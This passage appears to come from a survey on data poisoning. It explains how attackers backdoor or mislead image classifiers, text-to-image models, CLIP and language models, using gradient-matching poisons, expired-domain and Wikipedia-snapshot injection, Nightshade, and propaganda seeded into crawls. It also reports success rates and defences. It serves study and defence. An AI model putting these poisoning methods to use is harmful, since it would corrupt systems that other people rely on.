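A(θ − αg_P) ≈ A(θ) − α⟨g_t, g_P⟩.

If the gradients point in similar directions, ⟨g_t, g_P⟩ is positive and the attacker's loss falls. The victim trains on correctly labelled images, but each step also moves the target closer to the wrong label. This still works when the early layers change, because the attacker has planned for changes in all the weights, not just those in the last layer.

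Geiping and colleagues prove that if the victim's overall training gradient stays aligned with the gradient of the attacker's loss and the steps are small enough, training ends at a point where the attacker's gradient is zero. The attacker cannot guarantee that alignment, because they design the poison using a single trained network with fixed weights, while the victim's weights change throughout training. But in a test on ResNet-18, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data. On clean data it became negative, which means ordinary training tended to increase the attacker's loss.

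With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in 90% of runs. Geiping and colleagues measured a success rate of 42.5% for MetaPoison, and 1.25% when they replaced their own attack's objective with feature collision. These figures come from only ten targets, with eight newly trained models for each.

Developers often shift, crop and flip images at random during training, a practice called data augmentation. Augmentation cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but when Geiping and colleagues applied the same random changes while designing the poison, the rate rose to 91.25%.

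They then poisoned ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Altering 0.05% of these images by at most 8 steps on the 256-level brightness scale made a ResNet-18 trained from scratch misclassify the target 80% of the time. Designing the poison took under four hours on one graphics processor because the attacker could start from a public pretrained model. They estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days. They tried only one target against Cloud AutoML, and the wrong label was the top prediction in one of five runs.

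### The same attacks under common conditions

Researchers had tested these attacks on different networks, with different amounts of poison and different limits on how much they could alter an image. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced four of the attacks in settings close to the originals, then changed one condition at a time.

When the victim used standard training methods, including data augmentation, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and that of the convex polytope attack from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target image from left to right reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%. This matters because an attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a car or a face rarely knows the exact image in advance. Some of the "clean-label" images were also so distorted that a reviewer would have noticed, including a poisoned image of a cat that was unrecognisable.

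Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark with the same rules for every attack. The attacker may poison 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data and change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. In the fine-tuning tests, the victim keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains a linear classifier on 2,500 images. In the other tests, the victim trains a network from scratch on the full dataset.

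| Attack | Reproduced in its original setting (%) | Fine-tuning, known network (%) | Fine-tuning, unknown network (%) | From scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.33 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Bullseye polytope | not reproduced | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 |
| Witches' Brew | not reproduced | not tested | not tested | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
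| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 |

Bullseye polytope, a later version of the convex polytope attack, was still very effective if the attacker knew the pretrained network, but rarely worked otherwise. When the victim trained a network from scratch, only Witches' Brew succeeded more than 3% of the time. The ranking also depends on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time against networks trained from scratch and Witches' Brew 32%, though the attacker knew the victim's architecture.

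The 26% for Witches' Brew is an average over three architectures, but the attacker designed the poison on only one of them. In their own run of the benchmark, Geiping and colleagues averaged about 30%, with 45% on the architecture used to design the poison and 8% on the least similar one. When they designed the poison on all three, the average rose to 41%. Much of the gap between the published and benchmark results therefore comes from what the attacker knows about the victim.

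The benchmark shows that backdoors become much less reliable in clean-label attacks, where the attacker has to keep the labels correct. It does not cover attacks that relabel images, so it gives no reason to doubt the high success rates reported by Gu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that these papers rarely consider clean-label attacks and that only about 20% use the standard ImageNet dataset.

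### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew* on 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10. They tried to make the model misclassify each airplane as each of the other nine classes. For each attempt, they poisoned 1% of the training data and trained the model eight times.

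The average success rate was 79%, but few attempts had a rate close to that. About 59% of attempts succeeded in every run, while about 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs. The average is far above the benchmark's 26%, but the two are not directly comparable because Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training method. They also trained each model for 40 epochs, while the benchmark used 200.

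Researchers could predict which images would be hard to poison without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each model classified the image correctly during training. Images that the models classified correctly early and consistently were harder to poison. For some classes, attacks on these images had an average success rate of only 47%, compared with 94% for the images the models classified correctly least often. This fits an earlier result from Shafahi and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded 70% of the time on the airplanes their network classified with the least confidence and 53% of the time on randomly chosen airplanes.

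The difficulty of an attack also depends on which wrong label the attacker chooses. Xu and colleagues estimate this effect by computing the smallest single step, along the gradient of the attacker's loss, that would make a clean model give the image that label. A longer step indicates a harder attack. Defenders can use these measures to find the inputs that most need protection, but an attacker who can train a similar model can make the same calculations and, if several targets are acceptable, choose the easiest.

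## Can an outsider get poisoned data into a training set?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could poison the large public datasets collected from the web. They found two weaknesses, one in datasets that consist of links and one in datasets copied from websites that anyone can edit.

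### Datasets made of links

Makers of image datasets such as LAION-5B, which has five billion captioned pictures, publish a list of web addresses, each with the caption that accompanied the image. The images in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy concerns also discourage the makers of such datasets from sharing copies. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years later.

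By then an address may return a different picture. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and the next buyer decides what every address on the domain returns. The captions still come from the published list, so an attacker who buys a domain controls the images but not the text.

Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 and later added three newer ones. They measured how many images were on expired domains and what share of the dataset someone could control by buying $1,000 worth of them. They also estimated how often people still downloaded each dataset. Six of the datasets illustrate the range:

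| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains (%) | Controllable for $1,000 (%, at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48 | 0.32 | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51 | 0.61 | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 7 |

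Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired. But when COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on cheap expired domains, because compiling it had taken nearly a year.

Controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 poisoned images in a smaller dataset, but their attacker could also write the captions. To test whether images alone are enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-style model on it. They chose images from domains that cost at most $1,000 in total. The attack made the model give a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. When the goal was instead to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, the attack succeeded more than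 90% of the time.

The researchers got the download figures by buying six expired domains per dataset and logging requests to them, without sending back any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also looked for signs that someone had already done this. One CC-3M domain had a new owner and different images, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious among the LAION-400M domains they sampled.

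### Copies of sites that anyone can edit

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes a complete copy twice a month, which developers use for training. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but if a page is vandalised when Wikipedia copies it, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently. The copying follows a regular, public schedule, so an attacker can estimate when a given article will be copied.

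From 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, Carlini and colleagues found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English articles would end up in the copy. The 6.5% figure is closer to the chance that one edit gets through than to the share of Wikipedia that one person could corrupt, because the estimate ignores blocked accounts and limits on how fast people can edit. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were more exposed than English. The damage would also depend on how much of a model's training data comes from Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and more varied dataset.

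### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers before publishing. Six of the ten datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download tool so that it rejects any image whose hash does not match.

Checking each image against its hash stops the attack but also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, so someone who used the check would be left with a third of the original dataset. Three datasets released after the warning still left the hashes out.

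The researchers suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so that it could include editors' corrections. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the copies.

Neither remedy works well for Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. It has no trusted original to compare pages with and no editors to correct them.

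### Contributors, contractors and repositories

Some systems learn directly from what their users send, as Tay and the spam filters did. Developers also fine-tune language models on instructions and answers, which may come from volunteers, paid workers or users of the product. These collections are much smaller than a web crawl, so one contributor can supply a larger share of the data, but the developer can also review more of it and may know who sent each item. A developer who combines many existing collections, as Wei and colleagues did, has to trust more people.

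A contractor who only collects or labels data has less control than one who does all the training, but may not need much. In Chen and colleagues' face-recognition experiment, five mislabelled photographs were enough to poison the system.

Public repositories offer finished datasets and pretrained models. A backdoor in a downloaded model can survive partial retraining, as it did in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign detector. But an attacker who uploads a model has to persuade people to choose it or take over an account they already trust. Carlini and colleagues' defences for datasets similarly assume an honest maintainer, and hashes don't protect users if someone has tampered with the maintainer's own list.

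### Nightshade

Artists can ask AI companies' crawlers not to collect their work, but a crawler can ignore the request. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) offers artists a tool that makes images harmful to train on. The tool targets text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which learn to generate images by training on captioned ones.

Text-to-image models train on huge datasets, but only a small part of the data shows any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, 92% of nouns each appear in fewer than 240,000 captions. So an attacker who wants to change what a model draws when someone asks for a dog only has to outweigh the clean images of dogs and similar animals.

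Suppose the attacker wants the model to draw a cat instead. The simplest poison is a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog. In Shan and colleagues' tests, 1,000 of these usually worked, but software that checks whether images match their captions can find most of them. Nightshade therefore starts with a real photograph of a dog, x, and its correct caption. It asks a clean text-to-image model for a typical picture of a cat, a, and searches for a small change δ that minimises

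‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖²,

where F turns an image into the features that the model learns from. As with the feature collisions in *Poison Frogs!*, a person still sees a dog, but the model learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. Real photographs of dogs vary so much that their effects on the weights partly cancel out, while the generated cats are all alike, so the poisoned images push the weights in a consistent direction.

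Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on a million images and updated three pretrained models with 100,000 images each. They counted an attack as successful when a classifier did not recognise the requested subject in the model's picture. Fifty poisoned images gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. The damage also spread to related words. In Stable Diffusion XL, 100 poisoned images gave a success rate of 85% on the chosen word, 76% on the most closely related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", and 5% on distant ones. Poisoning 250 subjects with 100 images each badly damaged the model's pictures of everything, though this took 25,000 poisoned images.

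These numbers look more alarming than they are because the updates are small. About 0.1% of the training data shows dogs, so an update of 100,000 images would contain about 100 clean pictures of them. Poisoning the model trained from scratch took a number of images equal to about 2% of the clean ones related to the subject. At that rate, an attacker would need about 4,800 poisoned images for a subject with 240,000 related clean ones.

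People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. That figure doesn't show how many altered images entered training sets, or whether enough of them targeted the same subject to affect a model. Shan and colleagues attacked only copies of models that they had trained or updated themselves, and they don't report that Nightshade has changed any deployed model.

### Poison Fountain and false posts

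Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, aims to damage language models by feeding bad data to AI companies' crawlers. A source told the news site The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies, Futurism reports. Futurism says the project could in theory do this damage, but gives no evidence that any company has trained on its data.

AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that groups with similar aims got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary draws on current web pages, so this is not evidence that the story entered any training data.

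Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who published a web page falsely ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater in tech journalism. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, the chatbots probably found the page through live search, because developers do not normally collect a new page, train on it and release the updated model within a day.

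### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which fits the suspicion that the articles are meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls this "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, however, its researchers mention only a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

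In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. A chatbot can repeat a false story either because it trained on it or because it found it through live search, and its answer alone may not show which. The Alliance for Securing Democracy takes the result as a case of propaganda entering training data, but NewsGuard's wording, which Meduza (2025) quotes, refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning search.

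A later test found much less repetition. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots. According to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025), 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of grooming and attribute the references to gaps in reliable coverage. If little else exists on a topic, a search may return propaganda even when nobody has tried to manipulate the chatbot. The two tests used different prompts, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

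The best evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. It found about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The pages had therefore reached a common source of training data, though they are a tiny part of its billions of pages.

DFRLab tested whether a model had learned from such material by giving Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it completed the rest. The test could not show whether models have learned from the Pravda pages, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of those pages existed.

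DFRLab did get the model to reproduce a 2023 article almost word for word by giving it the first sentence. The article, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. This is strong evidence that the model trained on the text, but it doesn't show that the model would repeat the article's claims in answer to an ordinary question.

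The same test found no trace of Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl contained nearly 10,000 of its pages.

### Filtering and access

One possible reason for that failure is that Meta removes duplicates, filters its data and scores it for quality before training. Other AI companies also filter and review their data. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, this makes commercial chatbots hard to poison, but specialised systems in hospitals and banks are more vulnerable because they often use narrower datasets and have fewer checks.

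Getting poisoned data into a training set may be harder than producing enough of it. Anthropic took part in the experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of different sizes. It believes the result helps attackers less than it might seem to, because their main difficulty was already getting the data in. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

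Carlini and colleagues show that an outsider can sometimes poison a dataset for little money when its list of links or copying schedule is public. If a company collects its own data and keeps its sources private, an outsider can still publish poisoned pages but can't tell whether the company will collect them or whether they will survive filtering. But if 250 poisoned documents are enough, filtering has to be very thorough, because an attacker who got 2,500 documents collected would still succeed if the filters caught 90% of them.

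## How can poison reach classes that have no training examples?

If an attribute-based zero-shot classifier was trained without zebra pictures, an attacker has none to mislabel. To make it mistake zebras for horses, the attacker has to corrupt either the zebra's description or what the classifier learns about stripes and hooves from other animals.

No published experiment appears to have poisoned the training data of such a classifier and measured the effect on unseen classes. The nearest evidence comes from work on labelling errors, altered descriptions and altered test images. A small calculation can still show how the poisoning would work.

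### How the classifier chooses a class

The classifier computes the score F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y) in two steps. It first uses the matrix W to turn the image vector θ(x) into a list of predicted attributes, â = Wᵀθ(x). It then compares that list with each class's description, φ(y), by computing âᵀφ(y). Training adjusts W so that the attributes predicted for images of each seen class are close to that class's description.

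In the generalised setting, where seen and unseen classes compete, developers often correct the lean towards seen classes by subtracting a fixed penalty γ from the score of each one:

ŷ = arg max over y of [ âᵀφ(y) − γ · 1(y is seen) ],

where 1(y is seen) equals 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. With a very large γ the classifier never predicts a seen class, and with a very negative γ it never predicts an unseen one.

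An attacker can corrupt three things:

- **Labelled images of seen classes.** Training fits W to these images, so wrong labels change W.
- **Descriptions of seen classes.** Training pulls images towards these descriptions, so a wrong description also changes W, even if every image has the right label.
- **Descriptions of unseen classes.** The classifier uses these only when it makes a prediction. Corrupting one changes no weights, so it is not data poisoning in the strict sense, and correcting the description undoes the damage.

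Some methods use the descriptions of unseen classes in training, so a corrupted description affects the trained model. Peng and colleagues explain that generative methods use these descriptions to synthesise image features for the unseen classes, then train on those features. Jayaraman and Grauman train decision trees directly on the unseen classes' attribute signatures.

### Mislabelled tigers

Suppose a classifier uses two attributes, (striped, hooved). Tigers are (1, 0), horses are (0, 1) and the unseen zebra is (1, 1). Each image vector contains its animal's two attribute values, without error. Class descriptions are scaled to length 1, so the zebra's becomes (0.71, 0.71). Training uses least squares to find the matrix W that brings the predicted attributes as close as possible to the descriptions of the labelled classes. With clean data, a zebra image scores 1.41 for zebra and 1 each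 for tiger and horse.

The attacker now relabels a share p of the tiger images as horses. Least squares settles on the average of the conflicting labels, so a tiger image maps to

(1 − p) × (1, 0) + p × (0, 1) = (1 − p, p).

A horse image still maps to (0, 1). Since the map is linear and a zebra's image vector is the sum of a tiger's and a horse's, a zebra image maps to (1 − p, 1 + p). Its horse score is 1 + p, while its zebra score stays at 2/√2, or about 1.41. When p exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the classifier labels zebras as horses.

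At p = 0.45 the scores are as follows:

| Image | Predicted attributes | Tiger score | Horse score | Zebra score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Horse | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Zebra | (0.55, 1.45) | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.41 |

A developer who tests only the seen classes against each other finds nothing wrong, because tigers still score higher as tigers than as horses until p reaches 0.5. The unseen class therefore fails before the class whose labels the attacker changed. Adding zebra to the list of candidates exposes the problem, because the classifier then calls tigers zebras at any p above about 0.29. This test needs no zebra pictures.

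Anyone looking through the tiger pictures would notice that over 40% of them had been relabelled. The amount of poison needed also depends on how many seen classes have the attribute. Here, the classifier learns about stripes from tigers alone. If the training set also included as many correctly labelled images of clownfish, which are striped and not hooved, the attacker would have to relabel about 83% of the tigers.

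*Towards Zero-shot Sign Language Recognition* (2022) describes a hand-shape attribute that belonged to only one training class. Adding it to the description of a class that the model had predicted would have sharply lowered that class's score, and the paper suggests that the lack of training classes with this attribute caused the instability. Nobody had attacked the model, but an attribute like this would be a good target because an attacker could control it by corrupting one class.

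### Zebras labelled as horses

An attacker may have pictures of an unseen class even though the developer has no labelled ones. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) proposes adding examples of an unknown class to the training data, labelled as a known class. The model then learns the new class as a variety of the known one. The paper suggests that such an attack could defeat an access-control system or make a "foe" look like a "friend". Its classifier is an ordinary supervised one, with no descriptions of unseen classes.

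The same trick works on the made-up zero-shot classifier. Suppose it trains on n tigers, n horses and m zebras labelled as horses. By least squares, a zebra image then maps to

(n / (n + 2m), 1).

The wrong labels reduce the predicted stripes but don't change the predicted hooves. The model labels a zebra "horse" once m exceeds about 0.71n, so with 100 tigers and 100 horses the attacker needs 71 zebras. The earlier attack needed only 42 relabelled tigers, but this one is harder to detect. Tigers and horses still get the right label even when zebra is a candidate, and a reviewer whose only options were "tiger" and "horse" might accept "horse" as the better label for a zebra.

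A deep network might need far fewer zebras because, unlike this linear model, it could learn the combination of stripes and hooves as a separate clue for "horse".

### Descriptions of seen classes

An attacker who can edit the table of descriptions does not need to change any images or labels. Suppose they replace the tiger's entry, (1, 0), with (0.6, 0.8), and the developer uses the altered table for both training and prediction. Tiger images now map to (0.6, 0.8), which matches the tiger's altered description exactly. The classifier still gets the seen classes, tiger and horse, right, even with zebra as a candidate. But a zebra image maps to (0.6, 1.8), which scores 1.80 for both tiger and horse and only 1.70 for zebra, so the classifier gets every zebra wrong.

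In a table this small, someone would notice if the tiger scored higher for hooves than for stripes, but real tables are much larger. AWA2, a standard set of animal photographs, has 85 attributes for each of 50 animals, and CUB has 312 for each of 200 kinds of bird. The values are typically based on how often annotators marked the attribute in pictures of the class, so a dishonest annotator could shift them gradually. Some systems instead use word vectors computed from online text. A person can't check these vectors by reading them, and anyone who can publish text online might influence them.

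The closest published attack to this is *CAT* (2024), a backdoor for concept bottleneck models. These models predict a list of concepts from an image, then predict the class from those concepts, and they learn both steps from labelled data. The attacker takes some training examples from outside the target class, writes a particular combination of concepts into their annotations and relabels them as the target class. The model learns to predict the target class whenever that combination appears.

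This attack would not transfer directly to an attribute-based zero-shot classifier, which has no second step to corrupt because it compares the predicted attributes with fixed descriptions. The attacker would instead have to corrupt the step that predicts attributes from images.

### Descriptions of unseen classes

*ATZSL* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a zebra described as a horse without stripes. No one could recognise a zebra from that description. The paper calls this a "poisoned scenario", although the description is changed after training.

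They tested much smaller changes than a missing stripe. Their attacks used the model's gradients to find the most harmful changes to the descriptions within a limit on the total change. On CUB, where attribute values range from 0 to 100, the largest limit was equivalent to changing each of the 312 attributes by about three points.

Zhang and colleagues report the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy with and without the attack, which is never lower than the smaller of the two. Under the most effective attack at the largest limit, their undefended model's mean was 3.7%, so its accuracy under attack was at most 3.7%. Random guessing among the 50 unseen birds would be 2% accurate. Even when the limit allowed only about one point per attribute, the mean was 21.7%.

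Their defence, ATZSL, alters the descriptions of seen classes in the most harmful direction during training and trains the model on both the altered and the clean versions. The model also joins the image and description vectors end to end before scoring them, because Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual product can amplify a small error in either vector. The defence raised the harmonic mean from 3.7% to 18.3% at the largest limit and from 21.7% to 40.2% at the smallest, a large improvement that still left the model far from reliable.

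The attacker in these tests had full access to the model, so the results show the score's worst-case sensitivity to the description. Someone who edited a public attribute table without knowing the model would probably do less damage with changes this small, but they could make larger changes.

### Random errors in attributes

Li, Chao and colleagues (2021), in *Make an Omelette with Breaking Eggs*, tested the effect of wrong attribute labels in training data. They generated pictures of toy bricks in eight colours and three shapes, and defined 160 classes by which bricks appeared together. Half the classes had no training images. They gave each brick in the training images a fixed chance of being mislabelled, so that a blue cube might be labelled as a red sphere.

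Li and colleagues were mainly testing a tool that learns to detect some attributes and annotates the rest automatically. When many labels were wrong, four generalised zero-shot methods did better on average with the tool's annotations than with the noisy labels. The researchers also adapted two older methods to do the same annotation. At the same error rate, the accuracy of these two varied more than the new tool's, depending on which labels were wrong. An attacker could exploit this variation by choosing the most damaging errors. The errors in this experiment were random, so they were probably less damaging than those an attacker would choose.

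In the tiger example, the result depends on which errors the attacker chooses. If the attacker also relabelled a share p of the horses as tigers, the two kinds of error would cancel out for the zebra, and its image would map to (1, 1) again. Random errors often cancel in this way, but an attacker can choose errors that don't.

Automatic annotation could also spread poison from a few attributes to many. On CUB, the tool learned 32 attributes from human labels and combined their parts to detect 207 more. For example, it could infer "red breast" from "red wing", "red head", "blue breast" and "green breast". Wrong labels for red wings could therefore affect every red part of a bird, though Li and colleagues did not test such an attack.

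Three of the four zero-shot methods did slightly better with these automatic labels than with all 312 human-labelled attributes. Li and colleagues think this is because the human annotators were inconsistent. If so, a developer may find it hard to tell deliberate errors from ordinary ones.

Testing the attribute detectors on seen classes may not help much either. Jayaraman and Grauman's method accounts for how often each detector makes mistakes. It correctly identified 43.0% of images of ten unseen animals when they measured these error rates on images of seen animals, and 54.2% when they measured them on the unseen animals. The detectors therefore made different mistakes on the unseen animals, even though nobody was trying to cause them.

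### The balance between seen and unseen classes

Peng and colleagues studied the competition between seen and unseen classes by altering test images. They attacked three recent zero-shot models on AWA2, CUB and SUN, a set of scene photographs. Their measure of success is

H = 2US / (U + S),

where U and S are the model's accuracy on unseen and seen classes. H falls to zero if either one does.

Peng and colleagues began with an ordinary adversarial attack. After five steps of it on AWA2, the ReZSL model's accuracy on seen classes fell from 84.8% to 0%, which made H zero. Its accuracy on unseen classes fell from 61.1% to 37.5%. They call this success "spurious" because the model was now assigning nearly every image to an unseen class. When they lowered the penalty on seen classes, much of the accuracy returned.

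They then designed an attack on the balance itself, which widens the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen classes. The results on AWA2, after five steps of each attack, were:

| Model | H on clean images (%) | Ordinary attack, original penalty (%) | Ordinary attack, best penalty (%) | Balance attack, best penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReZSL | 71.0 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 4.1 |
| PSVMA | 76.5 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 8.7 |
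| ZeroMamba | 73.0 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 5.9 |

Resetting the penalty helped ReZSL and PSVMA a lot on AWA2 but helped ZeroMamba very little. It also helped little on SUN, where ReZSL recovered to only 4.6%, compared with 39.2% on clean images.

Peng and colleagues also changed the predicted attributes without changing the predicted class. This raised ReZSL's average squared error on attributes by nearly 40% for unseen classes in AWA2. A correct class prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that the predicted attributes are accurate.

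None of this is poisoning, but poisoned training data could shift the same balance for every input. A developer who noticed the shift could try resetting the penalty, but this would fix only some kinds of damage. In the tiger example at p = 0.45, a penalty of 0.04 is enough for the classifier to recognise zebras again, but it still labels tigers as zebras. Correcting the tiger errors takes a penalty of −0.16, which makes the classifier worse at recognising zebras. Once p is above about 0.35, no single penalty works for both animals.

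Choosing a penalty also requires labelled examples of classes that the model treats as unseen. Developers usually get these by withholding some labelled classes from training, as Zhang and colleagues did with 13 of AWA2's 50 animals. Poison that affects only striped, hooved animals would not show up in tests on the withheld animals unless one of them had stripes and hooves.

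## How are image-text models such as CLIP poisoned?

An attacker can directly poison a CLIP class that has no labelled examples by publishing pictures whose captions mention it. No one reviews the captions before training. Direct poisoning of such a class isn't possible with an attribute-based classifier.

### What contrastive training rewards

CLIP trains on batches of N image-caption pairs. As before, f turns an image into an embedding and g does the same for a text. For an image x_j with caption t_j, the loss is

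ℓ_j = −log [ exp(s_jj / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_jk / τ) ],

where s_jk is the cosine between f(x_j) and g(t_k), and the sum runs over all N captions in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption. The temperature τ, which the model also learns, sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects that probability. A second term works in the other direction and asks which of the N images belongs to a given caption. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write out the full loss, which averages the two terms over the batch.

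Zero-shot classification uses the same fraction, with one prompt per class instead of the captions, and picks the class with the highest value:

p(c | x) = exp(cos(f(x), g(t_c)) / τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(f(x), g(t_k)) / τ).

At test time the model therefore performs almost the same task as in training, and an attacker who moves an image's embedding towards a class's captions also moves it towards that class's prompt.

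The gradient shows what one wrong caption does. Ignoring the scaling of embeddings to length 1, a training step on ℓ_j moves f(x_j) in the direction

g(t_j) − Σ_k p_jk g(t_k),

where p_jk is the probability that the model currently gives to caption k. The image moves towards its own caption and away from a weighted average of the captions in the batch, in which the captions it already resembles count most. If a photo of a dog has a caption about basketball, each step pulls it towards basketball. If the batch also contains captions about dogs, the same step pushes it away from them.

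### One image with many wrong captions

Carlini and Terzis built their targeted attack on this. The attacker chooses an image x′ and a wrong class, collects a set C of captions that mention the class, and adds the poison set

P = { (x′, c) : c ∈ C }.

The model only has to memorise the target image, as it would a mislabelled photo in an ordinary classifier's training set. The attacker therefore doesn't need to optimise anything or know the victim's model.

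Carlini and Terzis tried two sources of captions. They searched the training set for captions containing the class name, and most of the results were good enough, though some fitted badly, such as one about a basketball hoop on the side of a house. They also used the 80 prompt templates that OpenAI wrote for CLIP's zero-shot classification. They argue that automatically removing duplicate images, as is often done with web datasets, would not stop an attack that repeats one picture, because slightly altered copies no longer match exactly.

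They trained an open-source version of CLIP from scratch on two sets of captioned web images, the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. For each attack they picked a random image and a random wrong class from the 1,000 in ImageNet, then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. One model can hold many such attacks, so the whole experiment needed only 32 models.

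With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million, the attack succeeded 40% of the time under zero-shot classification. A random guess would pick the attacker's class once in a thousand tries. The poison rate was 0.0001%, about a thousandth of what an earlier attack on semi-supervised learning had needed. (In semi-supervised learning, only some of the training examples have labels.)

On YFCC, 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million gave a success rate of 20%. This was half the success rate on CC-3M, even though the proportion of poisoned pairs was the same and their number was five times higher. Carlini and Terzis nevertheless conclude that the larger dataset is not much harder to poison.

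### Why the captions have to vary

Poisoning CLIP is harder than poisoning an ordinary classifier in one respect. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so a network that fits a mislabelled image must learn to give it the wrong label. In CLIP, the caption embeddings also change during training, so training can bring a dog photo and a basketball caption closer together by moving the photo's embedding, the caption's embedding, or both.

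The attack works only if training moves the photo's embedding. If every poisoned pair used the same caption, the text network could learn to place that caption near photos of dogs, which would lower the loss and leave the photo's embedding where it was. At test time the photo would still be closest to "a photo of a dog".

Carlini and Terzis vary the captions because, with 50 different ones, the text network would have to move 50 embeddings, while the image network would have to move only one. Taking the captions from the training set probably also helps, because each one still appears with its original picture. If the text network moved them all towards a dog, it would fit those clean pairs worse.

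### A patch that works on any image

For a backdoor, the attacker replaces the single image with many different ones and puts the same patch on each:

P = { (x_i ⊕ patch, c) : c ∈ C }.

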